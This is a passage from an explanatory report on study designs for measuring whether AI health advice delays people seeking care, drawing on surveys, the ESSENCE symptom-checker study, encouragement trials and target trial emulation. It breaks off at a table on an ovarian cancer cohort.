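Surveys cover real decisions but rely on people's own accounts of them. In the West Health and Gallup poll of late 2025, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, and 22% said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, project that the 14% represents about 14 million adults. That seems too high, because 14% of the 66 million recent users estimated from the same poll is about 9 million, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

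West Health-Gallup asked respondents, in *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, whether there had been a time when, because of AI advice, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they "otherwise would have seen". To say yes, people have to estimate whether they would have seen a provider without the advice.

Respondents asked whether AI advice made them delay or skip care may wrongly answer either yes or no. A man with a sore shoulder may think he ought to see someone about it, then read that most strains heal within two weeks and never make an appointment. He may sincerely answer yes, although he ignored three previous injuries and would probably have ignored this one anyway. A woman may answer no because she still believes she will make an appointment, even though a chatbot's reassurance is the reason she has put it off for months.

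A person who answered yes may also have skipped an unnecessary visit, or gone the following month, which would be a delay rather than a missed visit. The 14% therefore does not measure the share of users whom AI harmed. Subtracting it from the 22% would not give a net benefit either, because someone can find one problem earlier and skip a visit about another, and finding a problem earlier does not necessarily mean seeing a doctor earlier.

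KFF's March 2026 poll asked about something easier to remember, which was whether people followed up with a doctor or other provider after using AI for health advice. Among adults who had used AI for this in the past year, 58% of those who sought physical health advice followed up, compared with 42% of those who sought mental health advice. But not following up is a sign of delay only if the person needed a visit and would have made one without AI. Many people were asking about treatments or test results, and some of those who asked about symptoms will have had only a minor illness such as a cold.

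Young adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had used it and not followed up, so about 58% of the young users did not follow up. They may have had milder problems. Many had turned to AI because they could not easily see a doctor, so they might not have seen one anyway.

The effect is no easier to see in national totals. Swenson and Sanders conclude from the polls that AI has not, on the whole, stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional for health information in the past year. But that share would include someone who saw a dentist in March and skipped a visit about chest pain in June. If AI had prevented one visit in twenty, the share might hardly have moved.

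Two surveys outside the United States asked whether AI had led people to seek care or to put it off. *Generative AI use before medical visits* surveyed Polish social media users, including 519 who had used AI before a consultation. Of these, 35.5% said AI had sped up their decision to contact a doctor, 18.7% said it had delayed the decision, 14.3% said they had decided not to go, and 31.6% reported no influence. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that 22.3% of participants in Saudi Arabia had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it.

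In both surveys, the share of people who sought care sooner was close to the share who delayed or did not go. In the Polish survey, 35.5% went sooner and 33.0% delayed or did not go. If these answers are roughly right, AI advice could be changing the timing of many people's visits while leaving the average almost the same. But the Polish results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked separately, 52.2% of the same 519 people said they had scheduled a visit sooner after using AI, far more than the 35.5% who said it had sped up their decision. Social media recruitment may also have attracted people with strong opinions about AI.

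### What people did: the ESSENCE study

Between November 2023 and October 2024, the ESSENCE study followed adults who used a symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The study, reported by Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) in *From Advice to Action*, compared the care people planned to seek with the care they received. The symptom checker, made by the Berlin company Ada Health, is a dedicated symptom-assessment tool rather than a general chatbot like ChatGPT. It reports likely conditions, with a probability and a recommended level of care for each.

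Participants stated where they planned to seek care, once before the assessment and again after reading the report. The app showed links to services, such as booking a video consultation, only after the second answer. The researchers then searched CUF's records for any visit in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people who had none.

Very few of the people invited reached the final analysis.

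| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to take part | 33,746 | |
| Consented | 20,387 | 60% |
| Answered the first question and completed the assessment | 16,159 | 79% |
| Answered the questions after the report | 4,812 | 30% |
| Shared the report with CUF | 1,533 | 32% |
| Remained after test cases and duplicates were removed | 1,470 | 96% |
| Had known behaviour | 721 | 49% |

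The 721 are 2% of those invited and 4% of those who completed the assessment. The steepest loss came after the assessment, when 11,347 people, or 70% of those who had completed it, did not go on to the next questions. Anyone who felt reassured and closed the app would have dropped out here, including the people whose care the advice was most likely to delay. The next step, sharing a report with CUF, removed more of them, since people have little reason to share one unless they expect to go there. Only 7.4% of the 1,470 participants had planned to manage at home, compared with 13.7% of everyone who completed the assessment.

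The missing data on what people did after the advice are just as serious a problem. CUF's records showed what 529 people did and the email survey showed what another 192 did, but 749 neither visited CUF nor replied. Fifty people reported managing at home, so the share of participants who did so could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the missing 749 managed at home, to 54%, if all of them did.

Among the 717 people with both a stated plan and known behaviour, 28.9% used a less urgent level of care than they had planned and 17.2% used a more urgent one. Cotte and colleagues call these changes de-escalation and escalation. Another 41.0% used the level they had planned, and 13.0% had been unsure.

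| Level of care | Planned before the assessment | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | |

People can de-escalate without delaying care. Most of the shift was from specialists to primary care, and someone who sees a GP the same day instead of waiting three weeks for a specialist has de-escalated and shortened the patient interval. These results show where people went, but a study of delay would also need to compare how many days they took to get there.

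More people made an emergency visit (152) than had planned one (96). Cotte and colleagues nevertheless list reduced emergency visits among the benefits in their discussion, which contradicts their own count. Their summary highlights the 37 people who had planned to go to the emergency department and went elsewhere. Physicians could rate 29 of these cases and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. But 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one. The physicians considered 54 of these unplanned visits appropriate, out of 95 appropriate emergency visits in total.

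The rise may be partly due to who was missing from the follow-up data. CUF's records included every emergency visit there, but people who stayed at home were counted only if they answered the email. If none of the 749 people with unknown outcomes went to an emergency department, the 152 visits represent 10% of all participants. That is close to the 9% who had planned an emergency visit among the 1,338 people who answered both questions about their plans.

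### From advice to intention to action

The two questions about plans separate the changes that came straight after the report from those that came later. Of the 1,338 people who answered both, 67.0% kept the same plan, 9.4% switched to more urgent care and 8.2% switched to less urgent care. The share who were unsure fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. Overall, people planned slightly more urgent care immediately after reading the advice.

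Most of the shift to less urgent care happened between the second plan and the visit. Among people with a definite record of both the plan and the visit, only 45.4% used the level of care they had just planned to use, and 31.7% used a less urgent one. By the time of the visit, they had seen the booking links, some had probably got better or worse, and others may have found that the specialist had no free appointments. Cotte and colleagues had no data on who clicked which link, so they attribute the changes to the advice and the services together.

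Ratings of whether people chose suitable care follow the same pattern. Three senior CUF physicians, who did not know the tool's advice or the patients' plans, judged which level of care was appropriate for each visit. Excluding emergency visits, 30.0% of people had an appropriate plan before reading the report and 35.3% had one afterward, but 64.4% ended up with appropriate care. Only about 5 of the roughly 34 percentage points of improvement had appeared by the time people finished reading the report.

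Cotte and colleagues attribute more influence to the report. In their statistical model, people with an appropriate plan after the assessment had 2.84 times the odds of seeking appropriate care, and they made those plans before the app showed any links. But people who are good at judging their own symptoms would tend to make a sensible plan and carry it out with or without a symptom checker. In the same model, the appropriateness of the tool's own advice did not significantly predict appropriate care.

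ESSENCE had no control group, so Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much people's plans and behaviour would have changed anyway as the illness developed. A woman who plans to see a dermatologist about a rash may settle for a GP because of the waiting times, whether or not she has used an app. Xi (2026), summarising the study for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, still wrote in the headline that the tool "led to" more appropriate decisions about seeking care.

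The gap between plans and actions also weakens the evidence from polls. Only 41% of people in ESSENCE used the level of care they had planned, so Gallup's respondents might never have made many of the visits they believe they otherwise would have.

The same caution applies to the safety results. Five of the 207 people who de-escalated (2.4%) later needed emergency care, between 3 and 11 days after the assessment, one of them for worsening jaundice from hepatitis. Of the 132 who went straight to the emergency department, 13 (9.8%) had to return. The people who went straight there were probably sicker, so this difference doesn't show that de-escalating is safer. The researchers could also have missed hospital admissions, because CUF requires a large deposit and many patients go to public hospitals, whose records the researchers couldn't see.

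Ten of the 11 authors worked for Ada Health or CUF, which both had an interest in a favorable result. This is less of a concern because the German research ministry funded the study and CUF's statisticians audited the analysis independently of Ada. The physicians' ratings were also blinded, although the physicians worked for CUF.

The results are also hard to apply to ChatGPT. Ada's tool recommended self-care or a pharmacy to only 12% of participants, so the study offers little information about what people do when AI tells them to stay at home. Symptom checkers ask for details that chatbot users often leave out. Cotte and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Kopka and colleagues in which a symptom checker raised the share of correct triage decisions by lay people from 53.2% to 64.5%. Users of the symptom checker revised their judgement of urgency in 27% of cases, compared with 17%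 for users of a general chatbot. CUF's patients also had quick access to doctors, and the same advice could have a different effect on someone who cannot get an appointment for a month.

### Later studies of real users

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) provides stronger evidence on recorded visits. Researchers randomly offered some patients access to a chatbot and compared their medical care with that of patients who were not offered it. Only 17.1% of those offered the chatbot used it. Using it raised the probability of a diagnostic test by an estimated 16.1 percentage points and lowered the probability of another visit within two weeks by 7 points.

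These estimates are adjusted for the low uptake. Suppose 100 patients are offered the chatbot, 17 use it, and the group makes one fewer return visit than 100 similar patients who weren't offered it. If the offer had no effect on the 83 who didn't use the chatbot, the whole reduction came from the 17 who did, which is about 6 fewer return visits per 100 users. Researchers call this an instrumental variable estimate. It avoids comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who did not, but it applies only to patients who would use one if offered.

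The patients in the experiment were already under a doctor's care, so their return visits belong to the diagnostic interval or to later treatment, not to the patient interval. Fewer return visits could mean that the extra tests settled the problem sooner or that some patients with persistent symptoms stayed away when they should have gone back, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of visits alone.

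Companies have run much larger randomised studies inside consumer apps, but they measured other outcomes. *SymptomAI* (2026) assigned 13,917 people using the Fitbit app to one of five versions of an AI symptom assessment and measured the accuracy of the possible diagnoses. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 adults in the Google Health app to take part and compared a basic chatbot with two versions of a tool that helps people prepare for an appointment. Users of the preparation tools felt ready for their visit more often than users of the basic chatbot, but they answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before any visit could take place. Measuring delay would require a group without the tool, and every group in both studies used AI, so even with medical records the researchers could only have compared one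 version with another.

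## The comparison: what people would have done without AI

Researchers measuring delay must first define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. For AI advice, this is the difference in time to first presentation between using AI and using a named comparator, among people who have just noticed a symptom. The comparator is what a person would have used instead of AI, such as web search, a nurse phone line, a doctor or nothing.

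### Choosing a comparator

The woman who noticed a lump saw her doctor after 42 days instead of 21. Suppose she would have waited 21 days after searching the web. The table adds other comparators and a second invented woman. She has the same symptom but has no insurance and cannot pay for a visit. After a chatbot advises her to have the lump checked, she looks for a free clinic and is seen on day 75.

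| Comparator | First woman's wait without AI | Effect of AI | Second woman's wait without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 21 days | +21 | 75 days | 0 |
| Nurse phone line | 8 days | +34 | 40 days | +35 |
| Doctor | 4 days | +38 | not possible | undefined |
| Nothing | 60 days | −18 | 120 days | −45 |

The first woman lost more than a month or gained 18 days, depending on the comparator. The "doctor" comparator assumes that the person would have rung the surgery immediately, so it can hardly ever show AI speeding up care. That assumption is fair if the first woman was about to ring. The second woman did not have that option, and comparing her wait with an insured patient's four days would blame the chatbot for a delay caused by her lack of insurance.

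In real cases it can be hard to tell which comparator applies. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* mentions a self-employed woman in Wisconsin who routinely asked ChatGPT whether she could safely forgo expensive appointments. The comparator may be the appointment if she could have paid for it, and otherwise it is doing nothing or using another free source. Researchers should ask people whether they can afford care and what they plan to do before they read the AI's reply, because a reassuring answer may change what they believe they would have done.

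Many people would not have sought care even for a dangerous symptom. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* reports that 33.5% of symptom checker users with symptoms of any of five life-threatening conditions had not intended to seek any medical care. Some may have answered the question about their intentions at random to reach the assessment. But if someone really had no plan to seek care, bad advice can add little to the delay, while good advice could get them to care much sooner.

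The right comparator depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A health service choosing whether to pay for a chatbot or a nurse line should compare those two. A regulator considering restrictions on medical chatbots needs to know what people would use instead, which will be a mix that varies with country and income. Bean and colleagues used this kind of comparator by letting their control group use whatever they normally would at home. If the comparator is web search, researchers must state whether it includes AI-written summaries.

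### A trial that randomises encouragement

Researchers cannot make people at home use a chatbot, or stop them from using one. They can randomly choose whom to encourage. An encouragement trial of AI advice could work like this:

1. Recruit adults before they are ill, with consent to link their medical records, and ask them each week whether they have noticed a new symptom.
2. When someone reports one, record the symptom, how worried they are, whether they could pay for a visit and what they plan to do. Tell anyone with signs of an emergency to call an ambulance.
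3. Randomly assign the others straight away. Half receive a link to a chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. The other half receive a message of similar length that does not mention AI.
4. Record who uses AI in both groups, including other chatbots.
5. Search the records for everyone's first presentation, whether or not they opened the link.

Imagine that 5,000 people are assigned to each group, with these results:

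| | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 3,000 (60%) | 1,500 (30%) | +30 points |
| Presented within 14 days | 2,440 (48.8%) | 2,500 (50%) | −1.2 points |

The effect of the offer is −1.2 percentage points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone in the group to which they were assigned, regardless of what they did. It is small partly because the offer changed nothing for most people. About 30% would have used AI anyway and 40% did not use it even when encouraged. If the offer affected visits only through AI use, the 60 missing visits all came from the 1,500 people whose use it changed:

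−60 ÷ 1,500 = −1.2 ÷ 0.30 = −4 percentage points.

Of every 100 people who used AI because they were encouraged to, 4 did not see a clinician within two weeks but would have without AI.

This division magnifies the uncertainty too. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary between repeated trials, is about 1 point for the effect of the offer. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −3.2 to +0.8. Dividing by 0.30 increases the standard error to 3.3 points and widens the interval to −10.5 to +2.5, around an estimate of −4. A trial of 10,000 people therefore could not distinguish between AI keeping one user in ten away for two weeks and AI bringing a few in sooner.

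The trial would need about 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. If encouragement raised AI use by 17 percentage points instead of 30, it would need about 85,000 in each group. The trial would also become harder to run as AI use spread, because there would be fewer people whose AI use the encouragement could change.

### Assumptions behind the −4 points

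Random assignment alone justifies the −1.2 points, provided that researchers can trace visits equally well in both groups. The −4 points needs further assumptions.

The encouragement must affect visits only by changing AI use. A message about someone's symptom could break this rule by reminding them to ring the doctor. If the reminder alone led one extra person in 100 to see a clinician, the effect through AI would be −2.2 points instead of −1.2, and the effect among people whose AI use changed would be −7.3 instead of −4. The other group should therefore also receive a message.

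The calculation also assumes that nobody who would use AI if left alone would refuse it when encouraged, though a few such people would distort the result only slightly. Finally, one person's assignment must not affect another person's visit. If a woman in the encouraged group shows the chatbot's reply to her husband, who has the same cough and is in the other group, the two groups become more alike.

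Even if all these assumptions hold, the result does not cover the 30% who would have consulted AI anyway. These people may trust AI more and act on its advice more readily, and a regulator would probably care about them most. Researchers running a trial could learn about them only by persuading some of them to use something else, for instance by offering a free nurse line in place of AI. That design would also specify what AI is being compared with.

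### Existing trials start too late

*Directional AI Advice* shows that a large encouragement trial is feasible. Over about a month in 2025, the researchers randomised 12,498 online appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Immediately after booking, patients in the treatment group received a chatbot link and a message encouraging them to use it. This was about 25 hours before the visit on average. Patients had already decided to seek care when they entered the trial, so it could not show whether AI affects when people book.

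The study could show whether the chatbot led people to give up an appointment they had made, and the researchers found no sign of this. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, with no meaningful difference between the groups. The fall in return visits was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor. They also counted only returns to the same hospital.

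The AkuSym trial in Berlin randomised people later still, after they had walked into an emergency department or on-call practice and been through triage (Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care*). Half then used Ada's symptom checker on a tablet while they waited for the doctor. Such a trial can show whether an app helps the conversation with the doctor, but not whether it delays people in seeking care, because everyone in the trial had already sought it.

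### Imitating a trial with existing data

Without a trial, researchers can use records of what people chose to do. One way to avoid mistakes is target trial emulation: describe the randomised trial that would answer the question, then make the analysis of existing data follow its design as closely as possible. For AI advice, the plan might be:

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults with a new symptom who have neither consulted AI about it nor seen a clinician |
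| Strategies | Consult AI within three days, or search the web without AI |
| Assignment | Random in the target trial; in the emulation, adjustment for symptom, worry, income and access to care |
| Start of follow-up | The day the person becomes eligible |
| Outcome | Time to first presentation |
| End of follow-up | 90 days |

Eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up should all fall at the same moment, known as time zero. This happens naturally in a randomised trial, but researchers working from records have to choose time zero afterwards, and they often choose badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates.

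For AI advice, the most dangerous of these errors is immortal time bias. Immortal time is a period of follow-up when a person could not have had the outcome, because of how researchers defined the groups. The name comes from studies of death. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 patients discharged from hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. Researchers classed patients as users of an inhaled steroid if they filled a prescription within 90 days. A patient who died on day 10 without filling one was therefore counted as a non-user, while every user had to have survived until the prescription. Users appeared to have a 29% lower hazard of death.

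When the outcome is a visit to a doctor, AI users are "immortal" in the sense that they must stay out of care long enough to consult AI. Take 1,000 people who notice a symptom on the same day. Of these, 400 see a doctor on day 2 and 600 on day 20. On day 5, half of the 600 who are still waiting consult a chatbot, and it makes no difference to any of them. The average waits are:

- AI users: 300 people who waited 20 days, an average of 20 days
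- non-users: 400 who waited 2 days and 300 who waited 20, an average of 9.7 days

AI appears to delay care by more than ten days only because people who sought care on day 2 never had a chance to become AI users. A fair comparison starts on day 5 with the 600 people who had not yet sought care. The half who use AI and the half who don't both wait another 15 days.

The bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe a reanalysis of data on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which looks like a large benefit. Emulating a trial with the same data gave 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), in line with the real trial.

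A related error is to recruit people who have been consulting AI about a symptom for some time. If 100 people ask a chatbot on day 1 and its advice sends 40 of them to a doctor within the week, a study that enrols current users on day 8 will include only the other 60 and miss everyone whom AI hurried into care. The best-known medical example that Hansford and colleagues give is hormone replacement therapy. An observational study that included women already taking it suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease, but a trial found the opposite. When other researchers used the same observational data to compare women who started the therapy with women who did not, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

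### Giving non-users a starting date

People who never consult AI have no consultation date to start counting from. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* lists three remedies, two of which are described here. Researchers can match each person who starts using AI with someone who is still eligible that day and has not started, and count from that day for both. They can also treat every day as the start of a new trial, comparing those who consult AI that day with those who don't, and pool the results. The comparison on day 5 above is one such trial.

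The third remedy, clone-censor-weight, suits strategies that allow some time to act, such as consulting AI within three days. Researchers make two copies of each person's record and assign one to the AI strategy and the other to the no-AI strategy. If the person has not consulted AI by the end of day 3, researchers stop following the AI copy. If the person consults AI, researchers stop following the no-AI copy on that day. Someone who sees a doctor on day 1 without having used AI counts as an early visit under both strategies, which removes the immortal time. Researchers then give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble those they dropped. For example, if they drop half of the very worried people's copies from one group, each very worried person's copy that remains in that group counts twice.

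These methods fix the dates but do not remove confounding. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* argues that there is often no single moment when users and non-users are equally likely candidates for treatment, and that the weighting works only if the people dropped are otherwise like those kept. That is doubtful for AI advice. People may consult a chatbot on the day their pain gets worse, when they were also about to see a doctor. AI would then appear to speed up care. Daily symptom ratings made before each consultation would help, but medical records don't contain them.

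### Launches, outages and other natural experiments

Sometimes access to AI changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's symptoms. A natural experiment uses such a change in place of random assignment.

If a company releases a health chatbot in some regions before others, researchers can compare how visits change in each. Suppose first visits per 1,000 people a month fall from 100 to 97 where the chatbot has launched, and from 110 to 109 where it hasn't. The difference-in-differences estimate of its effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 visits per 1,000. This method allows for regions starting with different numbers of visits, but assumes that the numbers would have changed by the same amount without the launch. A bad flu season in one region, or a launch timed to coincide with a shortage of doctors, would break that assumption.

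An outage cuts off access to a chatbot unexpectedly, but the main problem is that it is brief. A four-hour outage could affect whether someone with chest pain goes to hospital that evening, but is unlikely to show much about how people respond to a lump they have been watching for weeks. People can also switch to another chatbot, and a wider internet failure might prevent them from booking appointments online. The effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose a region's emergency departments expect 1,000 patients during the outage, 50 of whom would have consulted the chatbot first. If losing access changes what one in ten of those 50 does, the total changes by 5, while chance alone can change it by about 60 in either direction. Researchers would need to pool many outages or obtain the company's records of who tried to log in.

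Outages and launches are both potential instrumental variables, meaning factors that affect care-seeking only by changing AI use. Random encouragement to use AI is the ideal instrument, and others need much stronger justification. Faster broadband might increase AI use, but it also helps people search the web and book appointments, and it is more common in rich areas. Small flaws matter more when the instrument changes AI use only slightly. If AI use is 5 percentage points higher in areas with fast broadband, and the share of people who see a doctor promptly is 0.5 points higher for unrelated reasons, the calculation will wrongly attribute a 10-point increase in that share to AI (0.5 ÷ 0.05).

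As of late 2026, no published natural experiment appears to measure how consumer AI chatbots affect when people seek care or how much they seek. In *Patient use of AI chatbots*, Hutnyan (2026) wrote in September that "next to nothing" is known in medicine about patients who start using AI on their own. One likely obstacle is that AI companies hold the conversation records, while health services and insurers hold the visit records.

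### Lessons from NHS 111 and symptom checkers

The closest precedent is NHS 111 online, a website and app for urgent but non-emergency problems in England. It takes people through a fixed set of questions and directs them to a service. It supplements the NHS 111 phone line and started on different dates in different areas.

Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, used the website's launch dates as a natural experiment. They analysed 18 areas with two years of data before the launch and at least one year after it. They estimated how monthly phone calls within each area changed with the number of online contacts, allowing for the season and the existing trend. For every 1,000 online contacts, assessed phone calls rose by 1.3% (interval −0.4% to 2.9%). The website did not noticeably replace the phone line, and the researchers saw some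 evidence that it might create new demand.

The number of people advised to go to an emergency department rose by 5.0% per 1,000 online contacts, and the number advised to contact primary care rose by 5.1%. These figures combine online and phone advice, so they would rise if the website attracted people who had never phoned. They also count recommendations, not visits. The emergency department result changed direction and was no longer significant when Turner and colleagues allowed for a curved underlying trend. They had to leave out Yorkshire and the Humber, where the website had run longest, because the phone data covered the whole region but launch dates varied within it. A similar study of a chatbot would need visit records for areas no larger than those in which the chatbot was launched.

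In their survey, 31% of online users had contacted no health service within seven days, compared with 16% of phone users. Replacing a phone line with software could keep more people away from care, but the 15-point gap could also be due to online users having milder problems or to who answered the survey. People had chosen which service to use, and there was no comparable record of how ill the two groups were. Of the phone respondents, 30% were 75 or older, compared with 7% of the online respondents. The response rate was 12% to 13% for the phone surveys and, before the pandemic, probably under 1% for the online one.

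NHS 111 online is also an imperfect guide to chatbots because it rarely advises people to manage a problem themselves, so it has few chances to reassure them falsely. Only 8% of the 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024 ended in that advice, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*.

Outside events can easily spoil a comparison, as research on another change in English health services shows. The Health Foundation's *How are total triage and remote consultation changing the use of emergency care?* compared GP practices that adopted digital triage early with those that adopted it later. In 2019, patients of the early adopters made 3% fewer emergency department visits, with no difference in emergency admissions. During the pandemic, visits fell by up to 51%, mostly because people everywhere were staying away from hospitals. The early adopters may also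 have been better run to begin with.

The phone line also provides a group who sought advice and got none. In 2022, callers hung up before speaking to an adviser in nearly 3.7 million calls, about 18% of the total. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* follows such callers to see whether and when they reach an emergency department, and a study of AI delay needs the same kind of analysis. These callers are an imperfect comparison group for AI users who would otherwise have had no advice, since some will have hung up because they felt better and others because they felt worse and called an ambulance.

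Few studies of symptom checkers have directly measured what people would have done without them. NIHR Evidence's *Impact of online or app based assessment for urgent health problems* summarises a review of 27 studies of online assessment services, only two of which were randomised. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) analysed use of Buoy, a free triage chatbot, but measured only the care people intended to seek. In another survey, *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, 14 of the 26 people advised to go to an emergency department said they had gone. ESSENCE traced real visits but had no comparison group without the tool.

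### Counting people who have not yet gone

On the last day of any study, some people will not have seen a clinician. Researchers know only that each of them waited at least that long, which is called a censored observation. Leaving these people out would remove the longest waits, and recording the last day as the date of their visit would invent a visit.

Methods for censored data use each person for as long as anyone was following them. Suppose 100 people report a symptom and 20 see a doctor in the first week. At the end of that week, researchers lose contact with 10 others. In the second week, 14 of the remaining 70 see a doctor. The share who have still not gone after two weeks is

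0.80 × (1 − 14 ÷ 70) = 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%,

so an estimated 36% have gone. Counting the 10 lost people as non-attenders would give 34%, and leaving them out would give 38%. The calculation, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that people who drop out would have gone at the same rate as those who stay. If reassured AI users are the ones who stop answering messages, that assumption fails, and linked medical records are a better remedy than a cleverer formula.

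Researchers should count recovery, like death, as a separate outcome rather than as loss to follow-up, because someone whose cough has cleared up is no longer waiting to see a doctor about it. Suppose 100 people have coughs. In the first week, 20 see a doctor, and then 50 others recover. Of the 30 still coughing, 15 see a doctor in the second week, so the true share who saw a doctor is 35%. If researchers treated the 50 who recovered as lost to follow-up, the formula would give 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%, because they would be assuming that half of those 50 would also have seen a doctor.

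Researchers can still calculate an average wait if they count everyone's wait over the same period. In the earlier example of ten people with the same symptom, nine sought care after 20 days with or without AI. The tenth sought care after 60 days without AI but never did with it. If researchers count the days without care during the first 90 days, the tenth person's wait is 90 days with AI and 60 without. The averages are then 27 and 24 days, which correctly shows AI lengthening the average wait by 3 days.

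### Why urgency has to be separated

The −4 points in the worked trial could come from either of two very different patterns:

| | Share of people | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness that clears up unaided | 80% | −6 points | −3 points |
| Illness that needs a doctor | 20% | +4 points | −8 points |
| Everyone | 100% | −4 points | −4 points |

In the first pattern, AI leads to fewer unnecessary visits, and more of the people who need a doctor see one promptly. In the second, AI causes 8 in 100 of the people who need a doctor to stay away for two weeks. A trial that reported only the total would show the same result for both.

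Clinicians who do not know who was offered AI have to judge urgency from what people reported before assignment. Researchers cannot rely on the final diagnosis, because people who never sought care do not have one, and AI may have affected who sought it. The follow-up period should also vary with the problem. Fourteen days is far too long for a suspected stroke, for which researchers should measure time to care in hours. If someone has a persistent change in bowel habit, the same period is too short to capture most of the wait.

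Splitting the results makes the estimates much less precise. If 20% of participants have an illness that needs a doctor, each group of 5,000 contains 1,000 such people. With the same 30-point difference in AI use, the estimate for that subgroup would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, which is too much to distinguish −8 from +4. Emergencies would be rarer still, and the safety message in step 2 would remove most of them before assignment. A trial could therefore measure the effect fairly clearly for coughs and sore backs but leave it almost unknown for the most dangerous symptoms.

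## Cohort studies and the waiting time paradox: does a longer wait worsen outcomes?

Even if researchers knew how many days AI advice added to someone's wait, they would not know whether the delay did harm. It would be unethical to randomise people with cancer symptoms to a late diagnosis, so most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time. Researchers typically start with patients in a cancer registry, search their records for the first visit about a symptom, and compare how long patients survived when diagnosis came soon after that visit and when it came later.

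Cohort studies often seem to show that waiting longer improves outcomes. *Can we assess Cancer Waiting Time targets with cancer survival?* (Di Girolamo, Walters and colleagues, 2018) examined the English target of starting treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat. One-year survival, after allowing for deaths from other causes, was 89.1% among colorectal cancer patients treated within the target and 96.9% among those who waited longer. The comparison excluded everyone who died within 90 days of diagnosis, but palliative treatment, which eases symptoms without aiming to cure, tended to start sooner than treatment that might cure. The group treated within the target therefore probably included a higher proportion of patients who were beyond cure.

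This is the waiting time paradox: the patients diagnosed or treated fastest often die soonest, because doctors see the sickest first.

### How a harmful wait can look protective

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with the same cancer, 100 have severe cases and 100 have mild ones. Doctors diagnose 90% of the severe cases quickly, because those patients are obviously ill, but only 30% of the mild ones. After a quick diagnosis, 80% of patients with severe cases and 40% of those with mild cases die. A slow diagnosis raises both death rates by 5 percentage points.

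| | Fast diagnosis | Deaths | Slow diagnosis | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8.5 (85%) |
| Mild | 30 | 12 (40%) | 70 | 31.5 (45%) |
| All patients | 120 | 84 (70%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

A slow diagnosis makes death more likely for every patient in the table, yet mortality is 20 percentage points lower in the slow group because severe cases make up 75% of the fast group and 12.5% of the slow one. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication: the reason for acting quickly, here the severity of the disease, also affects the outcome.

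If the records showed which patients were severe, the correction would be easy. Giving severe and mild patients equal weight, mortality is (80 + 40) ÷ 2 = 60% with a fast diagnosis and (85 + 45) ÷ 2 = 65% with a slow one, which recovers the true 5-point difference. Real records usually contain only rough signs of severity. Suppose 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients have one such sign, however fast their diagnosis. Comparing patients with the sign to each other, and those without it to each other, reduces the false benefit of a slow diagnosis from 20 points to about 14. A study could therefore truthfully report that it adjusted for severity and still get the direction of the effect wrong. The error that remains after such an adjustment is called residual confounding.

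### The ovarian cancer cohort

Most studies of ovarian cancer have found that faster diagnosis made no difference to survival or was associated with worse survival. Some doctors concluded that by the time the cancer causes symptoms, it is too advanced for faster diagnosis to matter. Soppe, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Timing and Ovarian Cancer Survival*, examined whether the waiting time paradox could explain those findings.

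Soppe and colleagues linked North Carolina's cancer registry to insurance claims from Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers. Their cohort was 2,359 women with symptoms who were diagnosed with ovarian cancer between 2009 and 2019 and had been insured throughout the year before diagnosis. The diagnostic interval began with the first claim in that year for abdominal pain, digestive symptoms, swelling or pelvic pain. It ended with the first claim coded as ovarian cancer or the first operation that could have provided a biopsy, whichever came earlier. The researchers did not use the registry's date of diagnosis as the endpoint, because it does not reliably match when doctors first suspected the cancer.

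The median interval was 33 days. Dividing the women into four groups of similar size gives an uneven pattern:

| Diagnostic interval | Median survival | Cancer had spread to distant parts | Swelling at first visit | First visit was to an emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
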